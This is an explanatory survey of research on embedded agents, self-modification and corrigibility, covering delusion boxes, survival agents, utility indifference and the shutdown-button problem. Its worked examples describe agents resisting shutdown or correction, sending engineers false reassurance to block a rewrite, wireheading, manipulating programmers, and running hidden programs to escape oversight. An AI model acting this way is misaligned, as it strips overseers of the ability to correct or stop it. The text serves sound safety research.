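In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring study agents whose environment can change their memory. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* goes further in two stages. In the first, the agent's code and memory are both part of the environment, but a separate machine still runs the code. At each step, the agent proposes its next version, and the environment determines the actual one.

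This describes a correction quite well. The factory planner proposes to stay as it is, but the engineers may replace it. The proposal has a value of 88 units of output, as in the original example. An agent that can represent this situation can see what it would gain by preventing the rewrite.

An environment that can read an agent's code can base rewards on that code. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. No agent can therefore do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

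In the second stage, the environment also does the agent's computing. Let π_t be the contents of the agent's part of the environment at step t, and let ρ be the probability that the environment produces those contents, given everything before them. The function u scores the history so far, and γ_t is the weight given to step t. The value of a history is

V(π_(<t)) = Σ_(π_t) ρ(π_t | π_(<t)) × [γ_t u(π_(1:t)) + V(π_(1:t))]

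AIXI's formula includes a search for the best action at every step, but Orseau and Ring's does not. In theirs, the programmers choose the agent's initial state, up to some maximum length, and the environment then runs without any further choice. Orseau and Ring add that the programmers are part of the environment too.

They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells and scores 1 at each step while a particular pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy the heart, so the best initial state is one from which the agent learns to avoid them. The agent and its heart may drift away from their starting cells, and the boundary between agent and environment "may quickly blur or disappear".

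The heart is an extreme case of placing the agent's computation inside the goal's domain, because the goal is about a part of the agent. An engineer who wanted to change that part would be as much of a threat as a glider. But Orseau and Ring's equation can also score the number of live cells on the whole grid. They describe π_t as a window onto the part of the environment that determines the score. Designers can therefore define the goal's domain exactly even if nobody can say where the agent ends.

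The formalism is less helpful for building such an agent. Demski and Garrabrant object that it relies on a super-intelligent designer who considers reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it. Wyeth and Hutter think it captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions.

### Goals about what the universe computes

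In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares describes the learning problem an embedded agent faces, which is to use its sensory data to infer a universe that contains and computes it. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) attempts to solve this problem and to define goals without a boundary between agent and world.

Kosoy and Appel argue that drawing a boundary makes an agent's hypotheses longer. Because the laws of physics don't pick out one lump of matter as the observer, the agent also needs "bridge rules" to translate physical states, such as charges in a camera chip, into its observations, and its actions into physical signals. Mennen's toy world relied on a similar increase in length, since the physical hypothesis had to specify where to find the computer. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rules are probably longer than the laws of physics. Before it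 has much data, such an agent would consider itself about as likely to be a clump of dust in space as a robot.

A boundary between agent and world also distorts which events count as simple. "Every pixel goes black" is short to describe in terms of the agent's observations, so a hypothesis in which physics changes whenever this happens is only slightly more complex than one in which physics stays the same. The agent might then seriously consider whether covering its camera with a towel would change the laws of physics.

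Kosoy and Appel instead use joint hypotheses about what programs output and what state the physical universe is in. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, a program counts as running if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and a lamp lights up with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. These probabilities differ by 0.7, so the chance that the universe isn't running the program is at most 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the lamp lit up half the time in either case, it would provide no evidence that anything was running the program. The method requires the agent to have uncertainty about the output that it doesn't express as a single probability. Otherwise, as Kosoy explains in the comments, the answer to "is the universe running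 2+2?" is always yes.

The agent can then find itself in the universe by checking where its own source code is running, and its goal can be about computations. A selfish agent's goal is about its own code, while the goal of an agent that wants diamonds is about a simulation of the physics that defines diamonds.

Under Mennen's abstract goal, the factory's output is the same whether or not anyone runs the simulation. A factory goal in Kosoy and Appel's framework would differ because its score would also depend on which computations the universe is running. The physical computers that run the factory would therefore matter to a planner with such a goal.

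The framework also requires what Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make things worse. She explains it with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Having neither must be the worst outcome and having both the best. For such an agent, death is always the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never be a net harm.

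Commenters asked how this could describe people, who can imagine outcomes worse than death. Kosoy replied that she didn't know, and later called this the strongest objection to the framework. She still considers the framework her best guess about how an agent should reason about a universe that contains it. The framework looks discouraging for correction, because a selfish agent of this kind would see shutdown as the worst possible outcome.

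### When an agent learns that its boundary isn't real

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* keeps the boundary and examines what kinds of agents it allows. Xu and Hubinger model the cycle between agent and environment as four functions, "observe", "orient", "decide" and "execute". The "decide" function turns the agent's internal state into an action.

Their agent that avoided shutdown to protect its later approval shows a problem they see in all far-sighted agents that value only their own internal states or actions. Such an agent has a very small domain, but it must keep running to have those states or take those actions. If it expects 0.9 units of approval for each of 100 more actions, it would lose 90 units by being shut down now, so it would accept losing 10 units to resist. An agent that counted only the current step would have no reason to protect later approval.

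An agent could also value its "decide" function as a whole. Such an agent looks for the decision rule that people would approve of most, and people would give a low score to a rule that openly manipulated them. The agent has no direct incentive to tamper with their approval, but it might adopt a rule that only looks safe. The best rule also has to be short-sighted, or the agent will again have an incentive to avoid shutdown.

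All of this assumes a boundary between agent and world, which Xu and Hubinger call "part of the map, not the territory". They say it is unclear what an agent will do when it discovers that the boundary isn't real, but they don't expect it to lose its abilities, because people kept acting after learning that they were made of atoms.

The comparison offers some reassurance about competence but little about safety, because no one designed human goals to depend on a belief in a boundary. Xu and Hubinger describe two ways safety could fail. The agent might come to see itself as the whole universe, so that a goal about its own decision rule would become a goal about everything. Or it might start to count "become a different type of agent" among its actions, and turn itself into something without the safety properties its designers wanted.

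### Two tables for the same four worlds

Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, also developed a theory in which boundaries are useful descriptions. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), he calls each way of dividing the world into agent and environment a "frame", and many frames can fit the same set of possible worlds. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a function that gives the world that each combination produces. A small frame can be written as a table.

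Suppose one bit of the planner's memory can be 0 or 1, and a switch on the server-room wall can be off or on. The engineers turn the switch on to start a rewrite. There are four possible worlds. In the first frame, the planner is the agent and controls the bit:

| Planner's choice | Switch is off | Switch is on |
|---|---|---|
| Set the bit to 0 | 0, off | 0, on |
| Set the bit to 1 | 1, off | 1, on |

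In the second frame, the engineers are the agent and control the switch, and the planner's memory is part of their environment:

| Engineers' choice | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the switch off | 0, off | 1, off |
| Turn the switch on | 0, on | 1, on |

The second table is the first with its rows and columns swapped, and both describe the same four worlds correctly. So the planner's memory is part of the agent in one description and part of the environment in the other, and no further fact makes either description the right one.

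The tables still describe real differences in what each agent can do. Garrabrant calls something controllable if one row guarantees it and another row rules it out. In the first table, the planner controls whether the bit is 1 but not whether the switch is on. In the second table, the engineers control whether the switch is on but not whether the bit is 1.

A frame doesn't have to assume, as AIXI does, that the agent will always exist. One of Garrabrant's examples has a column in which a meteor hits the Earth before the agent is born. The agent can't guarantee that it will carry an umbrella, but it can guarantee that it will carry one if there is no meteor. A designer could include a fallen anvil in the same way.

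Frames can also be too coarse. If designers describe the worlds only by the switch's position, the two rows of the planner's table become identical. Garrabrant and colleagues treat identical rows as a single option, so the planner has no choice left. The earlier attempt to make a planner ignore its whole machine failed in much the same way, because it also removed the planner's orders.

### Whether a chosen boundary can constrain a goal

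Garrabrant stresses that frames describe what an agent can do, not what it wants. Suppose the factory produces 100 units if the switch is off and 40 if it is on, whatever the bit is. These scores are assigned to the four worlds, so they are the same in both tables. Redrawing the boundary doesn't change which worlds an agent with this goal prefers.

It does change what the agent can do about that preference. If the chance that the engineers turn the switch on is 0.2, both rows of the planner's table are worth 88, so the planner has no reason to prefer either. Suppose the planner has a third option: it can set the bit to 0 and send the engineers a false message that everything is fine, so that they leave the switch off. The columns now stand for what the engineers would have done without the message. The new row gives "0, off" in both columns and is worth 100, so the planner chooses it.

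Garrabrant proves that an agent can't both observe and control the same thing. An agent can "observe" something, in his sense, if it can take any one of its options when that thing is true and any other when it is false. If the planner could both observe and control the switch, it could adopt the policy "if the switch is on, do what turns it off, and if it is off, do what turns it on". Whatever position the switch was in, the policy would have put it in the other one, which is impossible.

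His proof implies that if the planner can observe the switch, the switch must have the same position throughout each column. Designers might want a frame in which the planner can respond to a correction but can't influence it. Using the proof, they can check that none of the planner's options changes whether the correction happens. The false message breaks this condition. Designers can leave it out of their table, but the planner may still be able to send it.

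A chosen boundary between agent and world can constrain an agent's behaviour if it matches what the agent can really do. Engineers can sometimes arrange this, particularly in software, which can provide a well-defined interface. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes language-model agents as a learned core connected to an engineered runtime through such an interface. But a physical system can have more options than its designers listed. Layzell's evolved circuits, for example, picked up radio signals from nearby PCs.

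A boundary that doesn't match can still work as part of how the agent plans, but its effect depends on whether it is a belief or a scoring rule. A planner that believes the original two-row table is complete will leave the engineers alone only until it learns otherwise. It could learn about the third row from a single routine message that happened to make the engineers postpone a rewrite.

A planner with a scoring rule can know all about the third row. If its formula fixes the engineers' decision at its default, the planner scores the false message at 88, the same as the other options, and any downside to sending it lowers that score. Learning that the planner is made of atoms wouldn't refute the formula, because the formula doesn't describe what the planner is made of.

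The planner still has to work out what the formula refers to. If the formula requires "my machine" to be held fixed and the planner later moves part of its work to a rented server, it has to decide whether that server is included. Listing specific hardware would avoid relying on the planner's idea of itself, but the list would go out of date. The planner might also edit the formula, and whether it has a reason to depends on how the current formula scores that edit.

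## Whether an agent whose goal depends on its own code resists being changed

An agent that can edit its own scoring formula has to put a score on the edit too. Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, studied an early version of this problem. They gave agents modelled on AIXI the ability to modify their own code, in an environment that could read the code but not change it. They then used a test called the Simpleton Gambit to discuss whether an agent would ever choose a modification that harmed it. They compared four kinds of agent:

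- A reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward that arrives with its observations.
- A goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and scores more if this happens sooner.
- A prediction-seeking agent scores whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can.

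In a companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite or delete the code as well. They also gave each agent a "delusion box", which lets the agent replace its observations with anything it likes. The box stands for shortcuts that a capable agent might find in the real world, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

When nothing can damage their code, three of the four agents use the box. The reinforcement-learning agent sets it to report the maximum reward of 1. It does this by the time it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to having such a box, where r is the reward it expects without the box (if r is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds). The goal-seeking agent fakes the observations that satisfy its goal, and the prediction-seeking agent feeds itself a predictable sequence. The knowledge-seeking agent mostly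 leaves the box alone, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has invented.

When the environment can alter or delete their code, these agents can score lower as a result. Ring and Orseau compare them with a "survival agent", which scores 1 at each step if its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can behave exactly like it. In their simplified case, the agent's code can change only into that of a "simpleton", which repeats one action forever and sets the box to report zero. The reward is then 1 while the original code is running and 0 after it changes, so the agent maximises reward by preserving its code.

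The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also come to resemble the survival agent, but using the box blinds them to the outside world, and they may need to see danger coming. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The knowledge-seeking agent keeps learning but becomes more timid. Most of these claims rest on informal argument rather than proof.

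An engineer with a patch is a threat to the code in this sense. The survival agent is harder to correct than the others because only its goal is defined in terms of its code. Suppose the patch makes the program run faster without changing any of its decisions. An agent that protects its code only to get reward has no reason to object. The survival agent would resist because its code would no longer match the original. In another of Ring and Orseau's examples, the environment deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action, then restores it. The agent eventually stops taking that action permanently. By the same reasoning, it would count a pause for maintenance as a loss.

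An agent whose goal covers its own machine isn't necessarily a survival agent, because the goal can favour some changes to the machine. For example, if designers deduct points for the electricity the processor uses, the agent can score higher when the processor is changed to use less.

### Three ways to score a change of goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) divides each action into two parts. One part affects the world. The other chooses the policy (the agent's rule for picking actions) or the utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. An agent that does not modify itself chooses its current policy or utility function again.

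They define three value functions. Let h be the history so far and h′ the history after action a and the observation that follows it. The present utility function is u_now, and u_next is the one that the action puts in place. Likewise, π is the policy that the agent is evaluating, and π_next is the one that the action puts in place. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less, and V is the value of carrying on from h′ with the policy shown:

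Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_next(h′) + γ V^π(h′)]

Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u_now(h′) + γ V^π(h′)]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_now(h′) + γ V^(π_next)(h′)]

The hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. The ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function and assumes it will keep following its present policy. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that it will act differently if changed. Later work compared agents much like these in the grid world with rocks and diamonds.

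Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove a theorem about each:

- For a hedonistic agent, it is optimal to switch to a utility function that always returns 1. Its value is then 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, whatever it does in the world.
- An ignorant agent gives the same value to every self-modification that accompanies a given action in the world. It may therefore damage itself by accident.
- If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function, in the situations that it actually reaches.

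The paper's example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that makes its utility function always return 1. The hedonistic agent types the command, and then only has to make sure that nobody restores the old function. The realistic agent foresees that the command would make it stop trying to win at chess, so it doesn't type it. The theorem doesn't rule out the realistic agent tampering with the chess program to receive rewards for games it hasn't won, because that changes its observations, not its utility function.

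An agent may be ignorant because its designers gave it a world model in which no action can affect the agent. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that an agent could also fully understand self-modification and still maximise the ignorant value function. A planner whose formula treats its machine as fixed is close to this second case.

All three theorems assume "modification independence", meaning that the utility function and the agent's predictions about the environment depend only on what the agent does and observes in the world, not on the modifications themselves. The machine is therefore outside the goal's domain. The assumption fails if the goal includes the processor's electricity use, because editing the code then changes the score directly. A realistic agent might delete part of its own program to save power if the saving were worth more than the loss in performance. The deletion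 would be a good choice by the original goal, but the theorem wouldn't cover it.

### A rewrite that the agent chooses, and one that it doesn't

Suppose an agent expects to score 0.7 if it keeps its present goal. If it rewrote itself to have a goal that is always satisfied, it would score 1 by the new goal but only 0.1 by the old one, because it would stop doing useful work.

| Agent | Score for keeping its goal | Score for rewriting itself | What it chooses |
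|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.7 | 1 | Rewrites itself |
| Ignorant | 0.7 | 0.7 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.7 | 0.1 | Keeps its goal |

If the developers were about to impose the same rewrite, the hedonistic agent would give up as much as 0.3 to ensure it went ahead, and the realistic agent would give up as much as 0.6 to stop it. The ignorant agent would give up nothing either way, because it scores both futures at 0.7. This case extends the definitions of Everitt, Filan and colleagues, who model only the changes that an agent makes to itself.

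But developers have little reason to install a goal that is always satisfied. A real correction is more likely to replace a faulty goal with a demanding one. Suppose that after the correction the agent would score 0.5 by the corrected goal and 0.1 by the old one. The hedonistic agent then loses 0.2 by being corrected, so it resists too. The developers could remove that loss by adding 0.2 to every score the corrected goal gives. This wouldn't affect the agent's later choices, since its options would keep the same order. The bonus would have no effect on the realistic agent, which judges the correction by the old goal.

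A hedonistic agent that has already rewritten itself is harder to correct. Restoring its original goal would lower its score from 1 to 0.7. Until then, it scores 1 whatever it does, so it can put unlimited effort into preventing the restoration without losing any points. Everitt, Filan and colleagues worry that such an agent might care only about surviving, though they say it might instead be indifferent to being shut down.

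They say the realistic agent will resist if its designers got its goal wrong and want to change it. It may also undo features that the designers installed on purpose. If they want its utility function to change as it learns about human values, it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. If they make it explore by occasionally taking random actions, it may remove that behavior, because random actions usually lower its expected score.

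The realistic agent's goal doesn't mention its code, but the agent still resists being changed, for the same reason the factory planner had for preventing a rewrite.

### Small mistakes that accumulate

If the realistic agent starts with a good goal, it seems to protect that goal. But the theorem about this agent assumes perfect optimisation, and *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the result does not hold without that assumption.

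They consider four imperfections. An agent may sometimes choose an action whose value is slightly below the best, it may have a slightly wrong utility function, it may have a slightly wrong model of the environment, or it may discount the future at the wrong rate. Only the first can make the agent steadily worse. If each choice can fall short of the best by up to ε, then the most it can lose after t steps of possible self-modification is, to within a constant factor,

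min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The second term is the most any agent could collect, so a loss that large means losing everything. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the maximum is 10. The formula then gives a loss of 0.01 at step 1, about 1.9 at step 51, and the full 10 by step 67.

Discounting explains the growth. With γ at 0.9, a loss of 1.9 that begins 50 steps from now has a present value of about 0.01, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may accept a modification that leads to this loss. If γ is 0.99, the agent gives more weight to the future, and losing everything takes more than 900 steps.

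With the same ε and γ at 0.9, a slightly wrong utility function can cause a loss of 0.2, and a slightly wrong model of the environment can cause a loss of about 1.65. These losses are larger at first, but they don't grow. An agent that optimises perfectly with slightly wrong knowledge won't adopt a change that it judges harmful.

The formula describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will decline this far or this fast. They also leave out any way for people to correct the agent, and they present the result as a reason to do more research on correction. A realistic, slightly careless agent would especially need correction, because its goal could gradually drift and at each stage it would have a reason to protect whatever goal it had reached.

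Like Everitt, Filan and colleagues, they represent self-modification as a separate kind of action from those the agent takes in the world. They admit that it may be impossible to define which events count as self-modification for an agent that is physically part of its environment.

### A computer made of the same cells as its world

A forum post, *Imagine a world where minds run on physics*, describes a model without any special actions. Its world is a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, the grid of cells that Orseau and Ring also used. Some patterns in the grid work as a computer. The computer stores a complete or partial description of the grid, including itself, using a programming technique called quining. It also has a register for its answer and "guns" that fire gliders (small moving patterns) according to what the register contains. Colliding gliders can build things elsewhere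 in the grid.

The computer's program searches for a proof that some value in the register would lead the world to a desired state. When it finds one, it puts that value in the register and the guns fire.

If the desired state is an empty grid, the program looks for a value that would wipe out everything, including the computer. If the goal is as many copies as possible of a small stable pattern, the computer may take itself apart and use the pieces to make them. Nothing in the model marks either act as self-modification, since the gliders that dismantle the computer obey the same rules as gliders that would build something a hundred cells away.

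The computer is inside the domain because its goal covers the whole grid, but it doesn't protect itself for its own sake. After its guns have fired, its goal may no longer depend on it, and rewriting the computer would then be as harmless as rewriting the factory planner after it had handed over a complete schedule. According to the post, the computer's values stay stable throughout because its goal is defined over states of the world and its model of the world is accurate.

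A commenter objected that this stability comes from defining the computer's action as the result of an undisturbed calculation, which rules out "brain surgery" from the start. In a real grid, a stray glider could hit the computer while it was still searching for a proof. The author replied that some undisturbed calculation at the beginning is unavoidable, and that the computer's single action might be to build a successor with the same goal and better shielding. This reply is discouraging for a developer, because the shielding would also stop gliders sent to correct the computer.

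The commenter then pointed out that the computer might build a slightly worse successor, which might build another slightly worse one, until the goal was lost after a trillion steps. This is an informal version of the decline that Tětek and colleagues calculated. The author agreed that the problem was hard, except where the physics is fully known and a proof checker approves each successor.

### How termination compares with carrying on

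Developers may also want to shut an agent down without replacing its goal. The probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next observations may add up to less than 1, as joint AIXI's may. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, which they define as never observing or doing anything again. If the probabilities add up to 0.95, the agent gives itself a 5% chance of dying at that step.

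An agent like this provably behaves exactly as if death led to a permanent state with a reward of 0, without being programmed to do so. Its attitude to termination therefore depends on whether its other rewards are positive or negative. Suppose it expects 0.6 per step for ten steps. Carrying on is worth 6 and dying is worth 0, so it avoids death. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes carrying on worth −4, so the agent takes any action that is certain to kill it. In most theories of reinforcement learning, subtracting the same number from every reward does not change behaviour.

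The proofs of these two results assume that the agent knows its environment. AIXI has to learn about its environment, and it can come to underestimate its risk of dying. Suppose it is unsure whether each step carries a 10% risk of death or none. Each step it survives is evidence for the safe hypothesis. After 20 steps, the odds in favour of the risky hypothesis have fallen to 0.9^20, or about an eighth, of what they were. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying eventually approaches zero on the path it actually follows, even when the risk is real. An AIXI that had survived many near-shutdowns might therefore stop guarding against them, but only because it had become overconfident. It could still believe that some action it had never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

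They suggest that negative rewards could act as a tripwire. An agent with such rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They acknowledge that an agent seeking its own destruction would also be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

The result applies to termination, not to rewriting. A rewritten agent keeps making observations and receiving rewards, so changing the sign of the rewards doesn't determine how the agent will respond to engineers who want to edit it.

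### Making the agent indifferent to its off switch

An agent might neither resist shutdown nor seek it. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest sign of defection. The AI's obvious response is to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes instead to make the AI indifferent to the detonation. Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets out three requirements for a switch that changes an AI's goal. The AI must not want to prevent anyone from pressing the switch, must not want to cause anyone to press it, and must want to keep it working even when the AI can modify itself.

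*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) tests this idea in a model where an agent takes a first action, a, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then takes a second action. One utility function, U_N, describes the agent's normal task, and another, U_S, rewards it for shutting down properly.

If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will pay to prevent the programmers from pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent will pay to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that such results follow directly from maximising expected utility and don't depend on anything peculiar to shutdown. The proposed solution is to add a correction, f(a), that makes the two cases equal in value:

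U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

The term f resembles the bonus that won over the hedonistic agent, but the agent recalculates f for every action. Suppose the agent expects 100 from its normal task and 10 from shutting down properly. Then f is 90, and the agent's total is 100 whether or not anyone presses the button. If interfering with the button would reduce the output of its normal task by 1, its total would be 99 in both cases, so it leaves the button alone. After someone presses the button, f is fixed, and the agent can get its highest total only by shutting down properly.

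Soares and colleagues prove that this agent won't give up any utility, however little, to change the probability of a press. It can still have reasons to prevent or cause a press, as the coin example below shows. The theorem also leads to a serious failure. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery obey the shutdown button lowers utility by 1 unit. Machinery that ignored the button would be disastrous in a shutdown, with a value of −1,000 under U_S.

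| What the agent builds | U_N if nobody presses | U_S if somebody does | f | Total if somebody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery that obeys the button | 99 | 10 | 89 | 99 |
| Machinery that ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent builds machinery that ignores the button. The correction fully compensates the agent for the disaster, because f subtracts the expected value of U_S. *Utility indifference*, a LessWrong page with the same title as Armstrong's paper, describes a related correction that also subtracts the shutdown goal. It reports an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein that this version is flawed, and advises never putting a minus sign in front of a utility function.

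The agent would treat its own code the same way. Whenever it acquired hardware, started a new process or rewrote itself, it would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Soares and colleagues say that another version of Armstrong's method avoids this failure, but makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

Their agent can also gain by pressing its own button. Suppose U_N gives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, it gets 5 on average. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so U_N is 10 whenever the button is unpressed. The correction makes the case where the button is pressed worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

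This is harmless with a coin. But an agent that couldn't reach its own shutdown button might commit to doing damage after any disappointment, so that people would press the button. It would also have a reason to manipulate programmers who were likely to shut it down after what it regarded as good news.

### Whether either placement repairs indifference

Soares and colleagues don't discuss local goals, so what follows applies their model to the two placements. The formula for U doesn't include the machine's location, so moving the machine doesn't change any of the numbers above. But each placement lets designers change the formula in a different way.

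When the machine is inside the domain, the normal goal can refer to its code, so designers could add 5 points to U_N for working shutdown code in every machine within the domain. Machinery that obeys the button would then be worth 104 and machinery that doesn't would be worth 100, so the agent would build the first kind. This works only for machinery inside the domain, and only while making it obey lowers the rest of the score by less than 5 points. A much larger bonus creates a different problem. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use huge resources to check repeatedly that it could shut down.

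The bonus also gives the agent a direct reason to care about one part of its code. If the developers later wanted to replace the shutdown code with a design that didn't qualify for the bonus, the agent would lose 5 points by letting them. It would also gain by finding something that took fewer resources and still counted as working shutdown code. Soares and colleagues make a similar objection to penalties for deception, which encourage an agent to look for methods that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They would rather build a system that never runs such a search than one that runs it and fails.

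When the machine is outside the domain, designers can hold the machine and the button fixed in the agent's calculation, which removes the reason to build the arm. If the calculation treats the button as unpressed whatever the agent does, watching the coin is worth 5, and building the arm is worth 5 minus the cost of the arm. Soares and colleagues suggest that this kind of counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem, but they leave the details to future work. The reasoning doesn't help with the building site, because an agent that assumes nobody will press the button still scores the obedient machinery at 99 and the disobedient machinery at 100.

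A small domain does make it easier to define a safe shutdown, wherever the agent's computer is. Soares and colleagues point out that this is hard in general. An agent constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped all its machines at once, while dismantling everything first could keep parts of it running for days. But an agent on a single computer that has had little contact with the outside world can save its state to disk and turn off the power. The factory planner is close to this second case, as long as it hasn't acted outside the factory.

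No algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will always obey a shutdown command. Before the agent runs a new program, designers can still check the program's behaviour over a limited number of steps, or accept only programs written in a form that makes a proof possible. Both options favour small, simple successors.

### An agent that accepts a change it dislikes

A commenter on the cellular-automaton post described a case where an agent should change its own goal. Agent A wants to fill the whole universe with a stable pattern. Agent B can read A's code and will destroy A unless A adopts the goal of filling only the upper half. By A's original goal, being destroyed might be worth 0 and filling half the universe 0.5, so A does better by rewriting itself.

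A realistic agent would make this choice. The theorem that such an agent makes only harmless modifications doesn't apply, because B reacts to the code itself, which violates the theorem's assumption of modification independence. Orseau and Ring's 2011 agents were in the same position, since their environment could also read their code.

Developers could get such an agent to accept a correction by making permanent shutdown the alternative. The realistic agent with the invented scores expected 0.7 from keeping its goal and 0.1 from a correction. If its present goal values permanent shutdown at 0, it does better by accepting the correction than by being shut down. It would still prefer any plan with more than a one-in-seven chance of keeping its goal, since 0.7 ÷ 7 = 0.1. Such plans might include escaping, or showing the developers one program while running another. So whether it accepts the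 correction depends on how well the developers control the machine and how accurately they can read what is running on it.

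## What present-day language-model agents show

Developers control some parts of a present-day agent's machine much more tightly than others. Most such agents are built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue it. The model only produces text. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes how ordinary software around the model, called the runtime, turns that text into actions. The runtime gives the model a goal, a list of tools and the results so far. The model writes out its reasoning and names an action. The runtime carries out the action, adds the result to the text and repeats the cycle until a stopping condition is met.

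An agent's runtime holds its memory, permissions, and rules for retrying and stopping. Information about these reaches the model only if the runtime describes them in text. The "Cartesian cut" is the interface between the model and the runtime. Developers find it convenient because they can record, check and restrict whatever crosses it.

The Cartesian cut runs through the agent's machine, with the model on one side and its memory and stopping rules on the other. Proposals for local goals assume a different boundary, called a Cartesian boundary, which would separate the whole agent from its environment.

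A local goal also needs a domain, and the closest thing to one in most of these agents is the workspace, the files and programs that the task requires the agent to change. Most agents' machines are partly inside the workspace and partly outside it. The table shows which parts of a typical coding agent are inside and which are outside, and the last column gives ways a part can end up on the other side.

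| Part | What it does | Usual place | How this can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Determine what text the model produces | Outside | The agent can rewrite and run its own training program |
| Memory files | Carry notes from one step to the next | Inside | The agent leaves notes on a service that other agents use |
| Tool code | Carries out the actions that the model names | Outside | The agent's task is to improve its own code |
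| Stopping rule | Ends the run | Outside | Developers put the shutdown script where the agent works |
| Scorer | Judges the result | Outside | The scorer relies on records that the agent's code writes |

The cut can also weaken without any change to the workspace. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that models will learn to do work the runtime used to do, as developers reward them for completing long tasks with tools. For example, if a runtime ends a run after three failed attempts, an engineer can change that limit by editing one line. If the model has instead learned when to give up, the rule is somewhere in its weights, and changing it means retraining the model.

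### An agent whose task is to improve its own code

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace the proof with a test, because in practice nobody can prove that most changes are improvements. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents and repeats four steps:

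1. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes an improvement to itself.
3. It makes the change in its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The first agent could only run commands and view or overwrite files. The agents then gave themselves features such as finer editing tools and a procedure for trying a problem several times and choosing the best attempt. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of faults in real Python projects, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

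The workspace contained the tool code but not the language model's weights. Zhang and colleagues kept the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unchanged throughout the SWE-bench run. When they later replaced it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the problems and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. Much of the improvement was therefore in the runtime, where it could work with a different model.

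The agents also could not modify the program that ran the four steps, so none could change the rule that decided which versions to keep. This makes the experiment a poor test of the theorems on self-modification, which concern agents that judge their own changes. A Darwin Gödel Machine agent had little to gain by protecting its current code, because the system kept the old version in the archive. The archive also let the search recover from bad changes. On the way to the best SWE-bench agent, scores fell below the parent's at rounds 4 and 56 and then rose. A version of the system that kept only the latest working agent did worse.

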